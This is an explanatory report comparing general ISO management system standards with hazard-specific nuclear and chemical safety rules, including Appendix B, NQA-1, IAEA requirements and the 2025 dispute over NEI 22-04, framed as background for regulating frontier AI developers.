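# General management standards and hazard-specific safety rules in the nuclear and process industries, and what they imply for frontier AI developers

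## Two layers of rules: general management standards and hazard-specific regimes

Companies that run nuclear power stations or large chemical plants work under two layers of rules. The first is general management standards, which any organisation can adopt. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the best known: ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental management and ISO 45001 for occupational health and safety. The second is hazard-specific regimes, which are binding rules or safety requirements that governments and international agencies have written for one kind of hazard, such as radiation or a large stock of toxic gas.

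The two layers overlap. Both require trained staff, controlled documents, audits and corrections, so a plant manager may encounter the same duty twice under different names. Regulators, suppliers and safety engineers disagree about which layer to rely on most and what the other should add. Anyone setting rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, faces the same choice. A general standard for managing AI already exists (ISO/IEC 42001), but the rules aimed at specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe are new and incomplete.

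### Management systems and their shared structure

A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures, checks and reviews an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. Every company has one in some form, even if nobody has written it down. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical matters, define the term in much the same way in the directives that bind their drafting committees (ISO/IEC, 2021). Their definition does not specify what the objectives are.

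Most such systems run on a cycle known as plan-do-check-act. A company that makes pumps, for example, plans by setting a target for leaking seals and writing a procedure for fitting them. It does the work under that procedure, with fitters it has trained. It checks by testing pumps and auditing the workshop. Then it acts on the results by changing the procedure or the seal supplier, and starts again with a new plan.

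ISO has built this cycle into a common structure of ten clauses, listed in the *Annex SL Whitepaper* from BSI, the British standards body. The first three cover scope, references and definitions. Requirements begin with clause 4, on the context of the organisation, and clause 5, on leadership. Clause 6 covers planning, clauses 7 and 8 (support and operation) are the "do" part, clause 9 (performance evaluation) is the "check", and clause 10 (improvement) is the "act". ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and ISO 45001 all follow this order and share much of their wording, and a committee must justify any departure from the common text. According to ISO, the shared structure lets a company run its audits and management reviews once for several standards instead of separately for each.

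Two of the three standards were revised in 2026. ISO published the current ISO 14001 on 15 April, according to the certification company DNV, and the current ISO 9001 on 16 September. Global ACI (2026), the international body for accreditation, has allowed three years for the move from ISO 9001:2015, so certificates to both editions will be in use for some time. It says the ISO 9001 revision makes the wording clearer and puts more weight on leadership, quality culture and accountability. The 2018 edition of ISO 45001 is still current. ISO's national members received a draft revision in June 2026, and DNV thinks the new edition will probably be published in the second half of 2027.

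None of these revisions changes the drafting rule that matters most here. ISO/IEC's directives bar management system standards from including product specifications, test methods or performance levels (described as the "setting of limits"). ISO 9001 therefore cannot specify the wall thickness of a pressure vessel. ISO 14001 likewise contains no specific environmental performance criteria, according to the scope summary in ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026). Each company sets its own limits or takes them from its customers and the law. This allows the same standard to apply to a bakery and a reactor vendor, but it also allows two companies with very different levels of ambition to conform.

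Quality and safety are different. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually call Guide 51, warns drafters to distinguish their roles, but grants that quality requirements may be necessary for a product to meet its safety requirements consistently. A factory can make ten thousand valves exactly to the customer's specification, and they may still be unsafe if the specification is wrong. A good design is also little use if one valve in ten leaves the factory cracked.

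### What a certificate covers

Certification of a management system is an outside auditor's statement that the system conforms to a standard. ISO writes the standards, but separate certification bodies do the certifying. Accreditation bodies assess those certifiers, although a certifier may lawfully work without accreditation. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* explains that an auditor can certify only against a standard that contains requirements, not against guidelines.

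Accredia's *ISO IEC 17021 2011 Audit process* (2011), a presentation by the Italian accreditation body, describes a fixed programme that starts with a two-stage initial audit, followed by surveillance audits in the first and second years and a full recertification audit in the third. In the first stage, the auditors mostly read documents and judge whether the company is ready. In the second, they visit, interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the documents and whether the system has every part the standard requires.

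Certification covers less than many outsiders assume. NQA's *Management Systems Certification Guidelines* (2024), a certification body's account of its own work, says that NQA's auditors check whether a company's system addresses the legal requirements that apply to it, but do not audit whether the company obeys the law. IAF/ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* says that a certificate under this food safety standard does not certify the food or establish full regulatory compliance. *ISO Quality Management System* (Sims, 2025), a slide deck from the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes, says that nuclear buyers cannot accept a supplier on the certificate alone. The certificate approves the quality system, which can shorten the buyer's own checks, but the buyer still has to know enough about a product such as a pump or cable to judge it.

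A licence, by contrast, is legal permission for a particular activity, usually at a particular place. A power company may not load fuel into a reactor until the regulator has reviewed that reactor and granted a licence, and the regulator can attach conditions to the licence or suspend it. In a safety report, the operator of a single installation sets out what dangerous substances it holds, how they could escape, whom they would hurt and what prevents this. Officials examine the report, and under some regimes the plant may not start operating until they have accepted it.

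"Inspection" has two meanings. ISO uses the word to mean regularly checking a product against specified criteria, and gives fire extinguishers as an example. A regulator's inspection is a visit by officials who have the legal power to enter a site, demand records and order changes. Certification auditors, whom the company chooses and pays, have no such power. A company that loses its certificate may lose customers, but it can keep operating unless a law or contract requires the certificate.

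### Two definitions of risk

Both layers of rules often use the term "risk", but not always with the same meaning. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a general guideline that organisations of any kind can use, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. The guideline covers the risks that organisations face, and the objectives in its definition are the organisation's own.

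Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so the limit depends on society's values rather than the company's own.

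An invented example shows how far the two can differ. A company stores chlorine next to a town, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a release that would kill 100 residents. The company's objectives are steady output and profit. A release would cost it $200 million, but insurance would pay all except $10 million, so its expected uninsured loss is $10,000 a year. A smaller tank inside a second containment would cost $1 million a year. The managers record the risk, assign it an owner, buy the insurance, review the matter every year and leave the tank as it is. They have done well by the company's own objectives, because they have greatly reduced the uncertainty about profit, but by Guide 51 they have done nothing. The expected number of deaths is still 100 × 1/1,000 a year, or one every ten years on average, and the risk still falls on people nobody consulted.

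This result is not inevitable under ISO 31000. If a company adopts "no deaths outside the fence" as an objective, the two definitions nearly coincide, but the company decides whether to adopt it. Guide 51 has a weakness too, because it relies on the values of society, and somebody (in practice often a regulator) has to turn those values into a number.

The two definitions also differ in what counts as dealing with a risk. Under ISO 31000, buying insurance is one way to treat a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) prefers the term "risk mitigation" because transferring or accepting a risk does not reduce the harm. Its review of frontier AI follows the sequence of steps in ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content, because protecting human life is the main objective in that setting. That seems right for any hazard whose victims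 are mostly outsiders. Guide 51 also sets a fixed order for safety measures. Designers first remove the hazard or reduce it through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions, since guards can fail and users may ignore instructions.

ISO 45001:2018 contains both ideas of risk. It takes the general definition, an effect of uncertainty, from the common structure. It also adds a narrower definition of risk as the likelihood of a work-related hazardous event or exposure, combined with the severity of the injury and ill health it can cause. The EU's railway agency (ERA) reproduces this definition in its glossary entry *Occupational health and safety risk / OH&S risk*. The narrower definition is close to the one in Guide 51. According to DNV, the draft revision drops the general one.

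### Process safety and occupational safety

Another distinction among the standards is between occupational safety and process safety. Occupational safety is the prevention of injury and illness among workers, most of it from everyday events such as falls. Its measures include handrails, gloves and lifting rules. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes. It depends on relief valves, corrosion surveys, working alarms and management of change, the formal review of a proposed modification to find the hazards it would create.

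Trends in injuries are also easier to detect than changes in the risk of a major release. A site with a thousand workers will usually log enough injuries for its managers to see within a few years whether the injury rate is falling. Major releases are too rare for that. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic release each year has about a 98% chance (0.999^20) of going twenty years without one. A plant ten times as dangerous, with a 1 in 100 chance each year, still has about an 82% chance. Twenty clean years hardly distinguish the two plants, so anyone who wants to know the condition of the second has to look at its valves and maintenance backlog instead of its accident record.

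The wording of ISO 45001 covers explosions that injure workers as well as falls from ladders, but explosions are not its main focus. DNV reports that the draft revision's additions to hazard identification include remote work, digital platform work, psychosocial hazards and the effects of climate change. Other new text deals with well-being and the return to work after illness. These subjects are sensible for a standard used by both insurance offices and refineries, but a refinery needs much more than this from its safety rules.

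### The main regimes

The hazard-specific regimes supply that further detail for their own industries. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces quality assurance rules known as Appendix B, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces a standard on process safety management. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety requirements that national regulators draw on. In the European Union, the Seveso directives, named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976, govern sites with large stocks of dangerous substances. In the table, a safety-related item is a structure, system or component that a nuclear plant relies on to prevent or limit a serious accident, and a threshold quantity is the amount of a substance at which a regime begins to apply.

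| Regime | Hazard | Legal force | Trigger | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001, ISO 14001, ISO 45001 | No single hazard; quality, environment, workers' health and safety | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires them | The company's decision or a customer's demand | Certification bodies |
| ISO 19443 | Faulty supplies to nuclear plants | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it | Supplying products or services important to nuclear safety | Certification bodies and customers |
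| ISO/IEC 42001 | No single hazard; management of AI | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it | The company's decision or a customer's demand | Certification bodies |
| Appendix B (US) | Reactor accidents | Binding federal regulation | Seeking or holding a nuclear plant licence; covers safety-related items | The NRC; plant owners audit their suppliers |
| IAEA safety requirements | Radiation | Not generally binding on states until they adopt them in national law | Running a facility or activity with radiation risks | National regulators; IAEA review teams, by invitation |
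| OSHA process safety management (US) | Fires, explosions and toxic releases | Binding federal regulation | Holding a covered chemical at or above its threshold quantity | OSHA inspectors; the company's own audits |
| Seveso III (EU) | Major accidents with dangerous substances | Binding through national law | Two threshold quantities, with heavier duties above the higher one | National authorities, by inspection and by examining safety reports |

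### Three ways to combine the layers

Most large industrial companies fall under several of these at once. A German chemical works may hold three ISO certificates and also answer to the Seveso authorities. Industries differ in which layer they mainly rely on, and much of the difference depends on who has to assess the hazard. In Guide 51, ISO and IEC ask every drafting committee to decide at the outset whether to assess the risk itself, for specific and known hazards, or leave the assessment to the company that will use the standard.

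US nuclear law is based on hazard-specific rules. The regulator has written its own quality requirements for safety-related items, and a supplier's ISO certificate is at most supporting evidence. Much of the thinking about what could go wrong is already in the rules before any company applies them. The drawback is that suppliers need a separate system, and some of them sell only a small part of their output to nuclear customers.

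Another arrangement adds supplements to a general standard, with requirements specific to one sector or hazard. ISO 19443 supplements ISO 9001 for nuclear suppliers, and ISO's list of management system standards includes similar supplements for railways and medicine packaging. In this arrangement, an industry committee decides what the general standard lacks. ISO and IEC formally allow supplements, but with some reluctance. Under the criteria in their directives, a generic standard should be broad enough to minimize the need for sector-specific variations.

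OSHA's process safety standard and the Seveso directives are a third arrangement, in which the law requires a management system for one hazard, the release of dangerous chemicals. Scholars call this management-based regulation. Companies must analyse their own hazards and run a system to control them, but they can choose most of the technical means. Like an ISO standard, the system includes procedures, training, audits and corrections. It is mandatory for any company above the threshold quantity, and government officials check compliance.

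## The case for nuclear-specific quality and management rules

US nuclear law puts hazard-specific rules first, and the case for doing so rests on how safety equipment fails. Under general quality management, companies learn a great deal from customer complaints. A maker of car starters soon hears about a bad batch because drivers turn the key every morning. But a reactor's emergency cooling pump may stand idle for decades apart from short periodic tests, and it may never have to do the job it was built for, which is to run for days in hot steam after a pipe bursts. A wrong seal or a weak weld can therefore stay hidden until an accident, when it is too late for a complaint to help.

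Designers install duplicate equipment so that a single failure does not matter, but a shared manufacturing fault can disable all the duplicates together. Suppose each of two emergency pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in 1 emergency out of 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 500 chance that the factory fitted both with the wrong seal, and that this disables them, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 480. That is roughly twenty times worse, and a third pump from the same factory would hardly help. The plant's safety calculations assume that each pump matches its drawings, so someone has to check this before the pump enters service.

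### Appendix B and its 18 criteria

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued nuclear-specific quality rules in 1970 as Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the appendix's introduction, the rules exist because nuclear plants contain equipment that prevents, or limits the consequences of, accidents that could put the public at undue risk.

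The rules' date explains much of their content. The companies that had to follow them were just starting to design and build reactors. Engineers at the time saw inspection and independent checking as the best ways to ensure quality, according to EPRI's *Analysis and Comparison of ANSI/ISO/ASQ Q9001:2000 with 10CFR50, Appendix B* (2003), a study from the power industry's research institute. Eight of the 18 criteria contain inspection requirements. The table groups all 18 by function.

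| Function | Criteria | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Organisation (I), quality assurance programme (II) | Assign duties in writing, train staff, give quality staff enough independence |
| Design | Design control (III) | Turn safety requirements into correct drawings and have someone else check them |
| Purchasing | Procurement documents (IV), purchased items and services (VII) | Pass the requirements on to suppliers and verify what they deliver |
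| Instructions | Procedures and drawings (V), document control (VI) | Work from approved and current documents |
| Making and handling | Identification of parts (VIII), special processes (IX), handling, storage and shipping (XIII) | Trace each part, qualify welders and their methods, prevent damage |
| Checking | Inspection (X), tests (XI), measuring equipment (XII), inspection and test status (XIV) | Inspect and test with calibrated instruments, and mark what has passed |
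| Faults | Nonconforming items (XV), corrective action (XVI) | Keep defective items out of use, and find the causes of serious problems |
| Evidence | Records (XVII), audits (XVIII) | Keep proof of the work and check that the whole programme functions |

A steel casing for an emergency pump shows how the criteria work together. The plant's owner classifies the pump as safety-related and writes an order that specifies the steel, the tests and the quality requirements. The foundry marks the casing so that anyone can trace it to its batch of steel. Qualified welders follow a qualified procedure, since nobody can judge the full strength of a weld by looking at it. An inspector who did none of the welding examines the result. If the inspector finds a crack, the foundry tags the casing and sets it apart until engineers decide what to do with it. If cracks keep appearing, the foundry has to find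 out why. If a similar casing fails at another plant ten years later, the owner can use the records to find every casting from the same batch.

The company that holds or seeks the plant licence remains legally responsible for quality assurance, even when contractors do the work. According to NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, applicants for an operating licence must explain how they will satisfy each applicable criterion, and licence holders must control later changes to their programme. Contracts apply the criteria to suppliers only as far as their work requires, so a laboratory that tests steel samples needs a less extensive programme than a firm that designs whole plants.

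Two features of the nuclear rules have no close equivalent in a general quality standard. Criterion I requires that quality staff have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", which presupposes that cost and schedule will sometimes conflict with safety. A related regulation, Part 21, requires plant owners and their suppliers to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, so a discovery at one plant can protect the others. ISO 9001 requires a company to obey applicable law but does not itself require it to warn a regulator.

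### How NQA-1 puts the criteria into practice

Appendix B is a few pages long, and most of it states what a company must achieve without much detail on how. Companies usually get that detail from a standard called NQA-1, which ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, first issued in 1979. NQA-1 has always used the 18 headings of Appendix B. Much of its material came from an older set of standards on narrow subjects, such as qualifying auditors or cleaning pipework.

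Training illustrates the added detail. Criterion II of Appendix B requires enough training to make staff proficient and keep them so. NQA-1 turns this into conditions that an outsider can check from records. For instance, a prospective lead auditor must have taken part in at least five quality audits in the previous three years, including a nuclear audit in the last year, and must pass an examination.

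NQA-1 also covers software, which none of the 18 criteria from 1970 addresses. It has requirements for software design and a separate part on software for nuclear facilities. The US Department of Energy (DOE) judged the 2000 edition a practicable choice for safety software at its own nuclear sites, partly because the standard keeps the people who verify a program independent of those who develop it and supports a graded approach, in which controls are stricter where failure would matter more for safety.

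The NRC does not require NQA-1. But NQA-1 and its predecessors are the only quality standards it has endorsed for meeting Appendix B, as NEI's *Utilization of ISO 9001 and Other Non-nuclear Suppliers for Safety-related Applications* (2025) acknowledges while proposing an alternative. A company that uses another method has to convince the NRC that it meets Appendix B.

### Two comparisons with ISO 9001 in 2003

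In July 2003 the NRC's staff reported on whether the agency could adopt ISO 9001:2000 for safety-related items. Their paper, *Approaches for Adopting More Widely Accepted International Quality Standards* (2003), is better known by its number, SECY-03-0117. In the summary by Sims, the staff found the ISO requirements less definitive in five areas:

- design control
- software control
- control of configuration (the match between a plant and its approved design) and decisions on nonconforming items
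- internal and external audits
- the training, qualification and evaluation of staff

The staff said they would expect supplemental quality requirements on top of ISO 9001 for nuclear work, but they did not conclude that the standard was useless. They accepted that plant owners could add the missing controls through their own quality programmes when buying safety-related items. They also noted the success of sector standards such as AS 9100, the aerospace industry's version of ISO 9001.

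EPRI published its comparison in December of the same year and found much less to object to. It split each criterion of Appendix B into sentences or phrases and looked for ISO requirements that would satisfy each piece. It counted about 69 specific requirements in Appendix B and 89 in ISO 9001:2000. The only piece with no match was the rule in criterion X that people must not inspect their own work. EPRI also found ISO 9001 less explicit about the independence of design checks.

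One review found five weak areas and the other one and a half, probably in part because they counted different things as the nuclear requirement. EPRI deliberately left out the standards that implement Appendix B, which contain much of the detail on software and auditors' qualifications. It also accepted general ISO wording as a match if it served the same basic objective. On that test, a sentence requiring managers to provide competent staff can match a page of conditions on who may lead an audit. EPRI's result is therefore good evidence that the two documents address the same subjects, but weaker evidence that a supplier following one would do the same things as a supplier following the other. EPRI did not claim the latter, and did not compare the quality of the resulting products.

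EPRI also described a difference in scope. Appendix B covers items because of their safety function, and the plant owner must identify those items. Under ISO 9001, the supplier applies the controls that its customer's requirements call for. If the buyer forgets to specify that a valve must work after an earthquake, the supplier can conform fully and still deliver a valve that doesn't. ISO 9001:2000 did require suppliers to identify unstated needs for the intended use, but only where they knew that use, and a valve maker with many customers often does not. EPRI observed that general wording gives the supplier freedom, but it also leaves the customer with more to specify.

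### What the stricter wording is meant to catch

The NRC staff's list includes design control and nonconforming items, and for each the difference in wording corresponds to a recognisable kind of mistake.

| Subject | Appendix B and NQA-1 | ISO 9001:2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a design | Someone other than the original designer must check it, though the checker may work for the same organisation | The company must verify the design in the way it has planned and keep records; the standard does not specify who verifies |
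| Nonconforming items | The company must identify, document and separate the item and notify those affected. Under NQA-1, a decision to repair it or use it as it is needs a written technical justification and the same level of control as the original design | The company must remove the fault, prevent the intended use, or obtain permission to use the item from "a relevant authority" and, where applicable, the customer |

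An engineer designing pipe supports looks up how hard an earthquake would shake the building, but takes the figure for the wrong floor. Every later step of the calculation is correct. If the same engineer checks the work, they will probably miss the error, because the figure already looked right to them once. A colleague who starts again from the building data has a fair chance of noticing it. Criterion III of Appendix B requires someone other than the designer to check the design, and suggests several ways to do so, including a design review, a simpler alternative calculation and a test. Under ISO 9001:2000, a company could plan for designers to verify their own work and still conform. However, Appendix B allows the checker to come from the same office as the designer, and both may have learned the same wrong method.

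The rule on nonconforming items covers a decision that can look harmless on the factory floor. Suppose a valve body comes out a millimetre thinner than the drawing allows. It holds normal pressure in the test, the order is late, and a production manager asks to ship it. Shipping it is fine if the drawing had a generous margin, but the designer may have needed that millimetre for the pressure surge in an accident, which no routine test reproduces. NQA-1 requires the decision to be reviewed by people who can find out why the dimension was specified. Under ISO 9001, the "relevant authority" may be such a person or may be the production manager.

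The one definite gap EPRI found in ISO 9001:2000 was that it did not require independent inspection. The standard barred auditors from auditing their own work, but it did not stop welders from signing off their own welds.

Equipment that may reveal its faults only in an accident needs to be checked by a second person, even when the processes that produce it are good. ISO 9001's emphasis on good processes still has merit, because a welding process that rarely produces cracks is better than an inspector who catches most of them. EPRI recounts that from the mid-1980s American industry put more effort into preventing errors through well-controlled processes and individual responsibility for quality, and ISO 9001 reflects that change. Nor are the nuclear rules stricter in every respect. EPRI found points on which ISO 9001 exceeded Appendix B, but set them aside as irrelevant to its question.

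### The IAEA's answer: one system, with safety on top

Appendix B and NQA-1 are mainly about equipment and the work done on it. The IAEA's 1996 code on quality assurance at nuclear installations took a similar approach, and the agency's *Quality Standards* (2002) compares that code with ISO 9001. In 2006 the IAEA changed its approach with GS-R-3, which set requirements for the management system of the whole organisation.

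GS-R-3 is based on the idea that danger often arises between management systems that each work well. For example, a reactor may be shut down for maintenance that is running four days late. The finance department wants to restart the plant because each day of delay costs a million dollars. The quality department has a list of inspections, some of which it could lawfully postpone. Both departments can follow their own procedures, and the decision will still go to whoever has the most influence that week. GS-R-3 requires organisations to consider health, environmental, security, quality and economic requirements together with safety, and to place safety above all other demands.

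*Leadership and Management for Safety* (GSR Part 2, 2016) replaced GS-R-3 and kept the principle that an organisation must run one integrated management system in which nothing compromises safety. Under this rule, safety comes first when it conflicts with output, whereas a company that combines its systems under ISO's common structure still decides for itself what to do in that case.

GSR Part 2 has 14 requirements, and three of its themes go well beyond ordinary quality management:

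- **Leadership.** The IAEA distinguishes management, a formal function that gets work done to plan, from leadership, a person's ability to win others' commitment to safety. Managers at every level are supposed to provide both.
- **Safety culture.** Organisations must foster shared attitudes and behaviour that support safety, and senior managers must regularly commission assessments of them.
- **Graded approach.** The strictness of controls depends on the safety significance and complexity of the activity, and on what could happen if people plan it badly or do it wrong. A customer's wishes do not enter into it.

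The IAEA's requirements cover more than Appendix B does, including decisions such as whether to cut the maintenance budget, but they are much harder for outsiders to check. An auditor can confirm from two signatures that the welder and the inspector were different people, but can't confirm that way that a plant director would delay a restart when a junior engineer objects. Culture surveys and interviews help, although staff can learn which answers the assessors hope to hear.

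The IAEA's *Management System Standards* (2012), No. 69 in its Safety Reports Series, also examines what ISO 9001:2008 would need before a nuclear operator could rely on it. The report compares the standard with GS-R-3 and gives guidance on adding safety-specific management requirements so that an organisation using the ISO standard can achieve safety. ISO 9001:2008 was about satisfying customers with products that conform. Compared with GS-R-3, its largest omissions were that it did not rank safety above other aims, mention safety culture, or grade controls by the consequences of a radiation accident. The 2026 edition emphasises culture, but only in relation to quality.

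Meeting NQA-1 does not automatically satisfy the IAEA's requirements either. A companion report, No. 70, also titled *Management System Standards* (2012), compares GS-R-3 with NQA-1 and helps organisations meet both.

The IAEA took a decade to publish detailed advice on GSR Part 2. Until then, the general guide was *Application of the Management System for Facilities and Activities*, which it had written in 2006 for GS-R-3. The replacement, drafted as DS513, was at the editing and endorsement stage by August 2025. The IAEA was still answering comments that November, when it rejected Argentina's request to put the more familiar phrase "safety culture" in the title (IAEA, 2025). The guide came out in 2026, according to *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2026), a May notice from the Italian technical information service Certifico.

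The IAEA's August draft, *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025), turns the broad principles into more specific advice. A written safety policy should make clear that project schedules and the organisation's overall performance do not override safety. Owners should challenge senior managers on safety matters. Managers should protect staff who raise concerns from retaliation, answer them promptly and credit them for speaking up at performance reviews. Operators should make sure that their suppliers' management systems suit the work the suppliers do. Under the draft, an organisation may use general management standards to help develop its system. A Russian or French operator can therefore build on ISO 9001, provided the result meets the IAEA's requirements as its national regulator has adopted them.

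### ASME's defence of NQA-1 in 2025

The argument over ISO 9001 in the American nuclear supply chain reopened in 2025, when NEI, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to endorse its proposal, NEI 22-04. On 2 September the committee responsible for NQA-1 wrote to the NRC to oppose it. In the letter (ASME, 2025), the committee concisely makes the case for nuclear-specific rules, giving quite different kinds of reasons.

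Several of the committee's arguments rest on the wording of the standards. The committee argues that NQA-1 ties quality directly to nuclear safety and is stricter than ISO 9001 on design verification, purchasing, training, audits and nonconforming items. The 2003 reviews support most of this, but the committee goes further than they did when it cites SECY-03-0117 as a finding that ISO 9001 lacks enough rigour for safety-related uses "unless extensively supplemented". Sims's summary says the staff expected supplements but gives no indication that these had to be extensive, and EPRI's list of gaps was very short. The staff were also reviewing the 2000 edition, which ISO has since revised three times. Sims points out that the 2015 edition added risk to the planning process and dropped the separate clauses on preventive action. That edition did not add a rule that inspectors must be independent,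 so at least one of the old gaps remained.

Only one of the reasons rests on experience. ASME writes that the industry has used NQA-1 and its predecessors successfully for over 50 years. This is some evidence for the standard, since a badly flawed one would probably have caused visible trouble in that time. But there is no comparison group, because nobody ran a similar fleet of reactors with ISO 9001 suppliers and counted the defects. Accidents are too rare to show whether the standard works, and a good record could equally be due to duplicate equipment, the plant owners' own checks or the NRC's inspectors. The record also includes major quality problems at plants built under Appendix B, which a study that Congress requested from the NRC traced to management failures.

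The committee also predicts that a more commercial approach would lead to weaker design control, less effective audits, poorer software and materials, and less qualified staff. It infers these effects from the looser wording and gives no example of a defective part from an ISO 9001 supplier reaching a safety system, so the predictions add little evidence.

Another argument concerns who writes the rules. ASME develops NQA-1 through a consensus process meant to keep any one interest from dominating, whereas NEI represents companies that would save money under its proposal. This is a fair point about legitimacy, but ASME also has a stake because it publishes the standard it is defending.

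The letter's remaining argument, the size of the hazard, seems to be its best. If a weak rule lets bad parts into emergency systems, the evidence may not appear until an accident, when those systems have to work, so it is reasonable to ask those who want to relax the rule to show that their alternative catches the same faults. They could do so without waiting for an accident. Plant owners inspect parts on arrival, and their records could show how often they reject parts from NQA-1 suppliers and from ISO 9001 suppliers working under extra controls. EPRI did not attempt such a comparison in 2003, and ASME's letter does not cite one.

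The size of the hazard does not determine whether strict rules should be in a separate standard or in supplements to a general one. An independent inspector catches the same cracked weld whether the requirement comes from NQA-1 or from an extra clause in a contract with an ISO 9001 supplier. The NRC's staff and the IAEA both treated the gaps in ISO 9001 as ones that supplements could fill. The advantage of a separate standard is that experts have already identified the gaps, so each buyer does not have to find them again and risk missing one. Its disadvantage is the burden on suppliers, and ASME's committee concedes that NQA-1 can look complex to newcomers. The committee's remedy is clearer language, more guidance and training, simpler audits and wider use of the graded approach.

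## The case for building on ISO 9001 in nuclear supply

Supporters of using ISO 9001 as a base for nuclear purchasing argue that a strict nuclear standard does little good if plant owners can't find suppliers willing to work under it. They accept that safety-related items need controls that ISO 9001 leaves out, and propose that buyers use the contract to add those controls to the supplier's existing quality system.

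### Why suppliers leave the nuclear market

NEI attributes the shortage to the cost of maintaining an NQA-1 programme in a market that seemed to be shrinking. Plants closed early this century, and the number of nuclear suppliers fell in the United States and worldwide, though NEI doesn't say by how much. Developers now want to build advanced reactors, but established manufacturers are reluctant to set up a second quality programme for them. Outside the power industry, EFCOG's *Procurement of Items and Services from Non-Nuclear Suppliers*, a guide for contractors at US Energy Department sites, also describes nuclear purchasing as a continuing challenge.

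A shrinking market drives suppliers out by spreading their fixed costs over fewer orders. Suppose a separate nuclear programme costs a valve maker $200,000 a year for auditors, training and records, however many orders it wins. That is 5% of nuclear sales of $4 million, but 40% if sales fall to $500,000. The company must then raise its prices steeply or leave the market. If it leaves and new reactors later bring the orders back, it has to pay for the programme again before it wins its first order.

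Buyers who insist on a separate nuclear programme may also lose access to more experienced manufacturers. A factory that makes 20,000 valves a year for refineries soon learns which castings crack and which seals leak, while a workshop that makes thirty nuclear valves a year learns much more slowly, although the factory's experience comes from ordinary service and not from accidents.

NEI (2024) answered early objections to its proposal in a set of slides. Critics expected quality to fall, but NEI replied that more competition would let suppliers distinguish themselves by the quality of their components. This works for things buyers can observe, such as dimensions or late deliveries, but competition gives a supplier little reason to improve something that nobody will see until an accident. Some NQA-1 suppliers also worried that ISO 9001 companies would gain access to work under the N-stamp,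 ASME's mark for nuclear components. Companies that have already paid for a nuclear quality programme have a commercial reason to oppose the change, and plant owners have a commercial reason to support it.

### Commercial-grade dedication

When no nuclear supplier offers a part, a plant owner can buy an ordinary commercial one and prove that it can perform its safety function. The industry calls this commercial-grade dedication. The buyer's engineers first identify the part's critical characteristics, the properties its safety function depends on. For an electrical relay, these might include the voltage at which it closes and its ability to keep working during an earthquake.

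The buyer then verifies each characteristic. It can test the relay after delivery, watch the manufacturer make it or study its past performance. The buyer can also carry out a commercial-grade survey, a visit to confirm that the manufacturer controls some or all of the critical characteristics. If the results are good, the buyer may treat the relay as equivalent to one made under Appendix B.

Dedication lets an owner buy a single relay from a company that has no interest in nuclear work, but the checks cover only the characteristics the engineers thought to check. The manufacturer designed the relay for other customers and may change it without telling anyone. If a new version contains a microchip where the old one had only a coil and contacts, a voltage test won't show how the chip's software behaves when the power supply flickers.

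Dedication also produces a lot of paperwork. In August 2026 the NRC told NUPIC, a group through which plant owners share supplier audits, that an owner who relies on a supplier's evidence has to keep the actual survey reports, not just a record of having reviewed and accepted them (Bollock, 2026, *NRC Response to NUPIC June 2026 Letter*). The rule is reasonable, since a later engineer can't tell from a signature what the survey examined, but it adds work to each purchase.

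NEI points out that plant owners already use dedication to put items from ISO 9001 suppliers into safety systems. So for many parts, the practical alternative to an ISO 9001 supplier with nuclear additions is the same supplier without them, followed by the buyer's tests, rather than an NQA-1 supplier. The additions would let the buyer influence how the supplier makes the item instead of only checking it afterwards, which is probably the best argument for the proposal.

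The NRC has already accepted something similar for one service, instrument calibration. Calibration laboratories commonly hold accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for laboratories, and separate NEI guidance lets nuclear buyers rely on that accreditation. The NRC does not require buyers to write Appendix B or Part 21 into calibration orders. This is only a partial precedent for ISO 9001, because accreditation bodies assess whether a laboratory is technically competent to make its measurements, while an ISO 9001 auditor does not judge whether a valve is well designed.

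### NEI 22-04 step by step

The proposal that NEI published in May 2025, NEI 22-04, is for buyers that already have a programme complying with Appendix B and want to use a supplier that does not. The buyer's programme covers the purchase from beginning to end, as follows:

1. The buyer defines the item and decides which Appendix B requirements apply to it. The item must still meet the nuclear design rules, including those on earthquakes and accident conditions.
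2. The buyer screens possible suppliers with a detailed questionnaire. Either side can stop here.
3. A team under a qualified lead auditor compares the supplier's quality programme with Appendix B and checks whether staff follow it in practice. The result of this gap assessment is a list of missing controls, and technical specialists join the team where it needs them.
4. The buyer describes the work and the extra controls. The supplier decides whether it wants the job and quotes a price.
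5. The contract makes the extra controls binding. It sets the functional requirements, staff qualifications and hold points (stages at which work stops until the buyer has approved or inspected it).
6. The buyer audits the supplier from time to time to confirm that it follows both its own programme and the additions.

NEI has already done the general comparison for ISO 9001:2015, so that each buyer need not start again. It divides Appendix B into 44 requirements and finds that ISO 9001 meets 35 of them. For the other nine, the buyer has to add something to the contract. Three of the nine concern design: independent checking, control of changes, and coordination between organisations that share the design work. The others are:

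- the supplier's responsibility for work it delegates
- the independence of quality staff from cost and schedule
- written procedures that meet nuclear rules
- quality programmes at subcontractors
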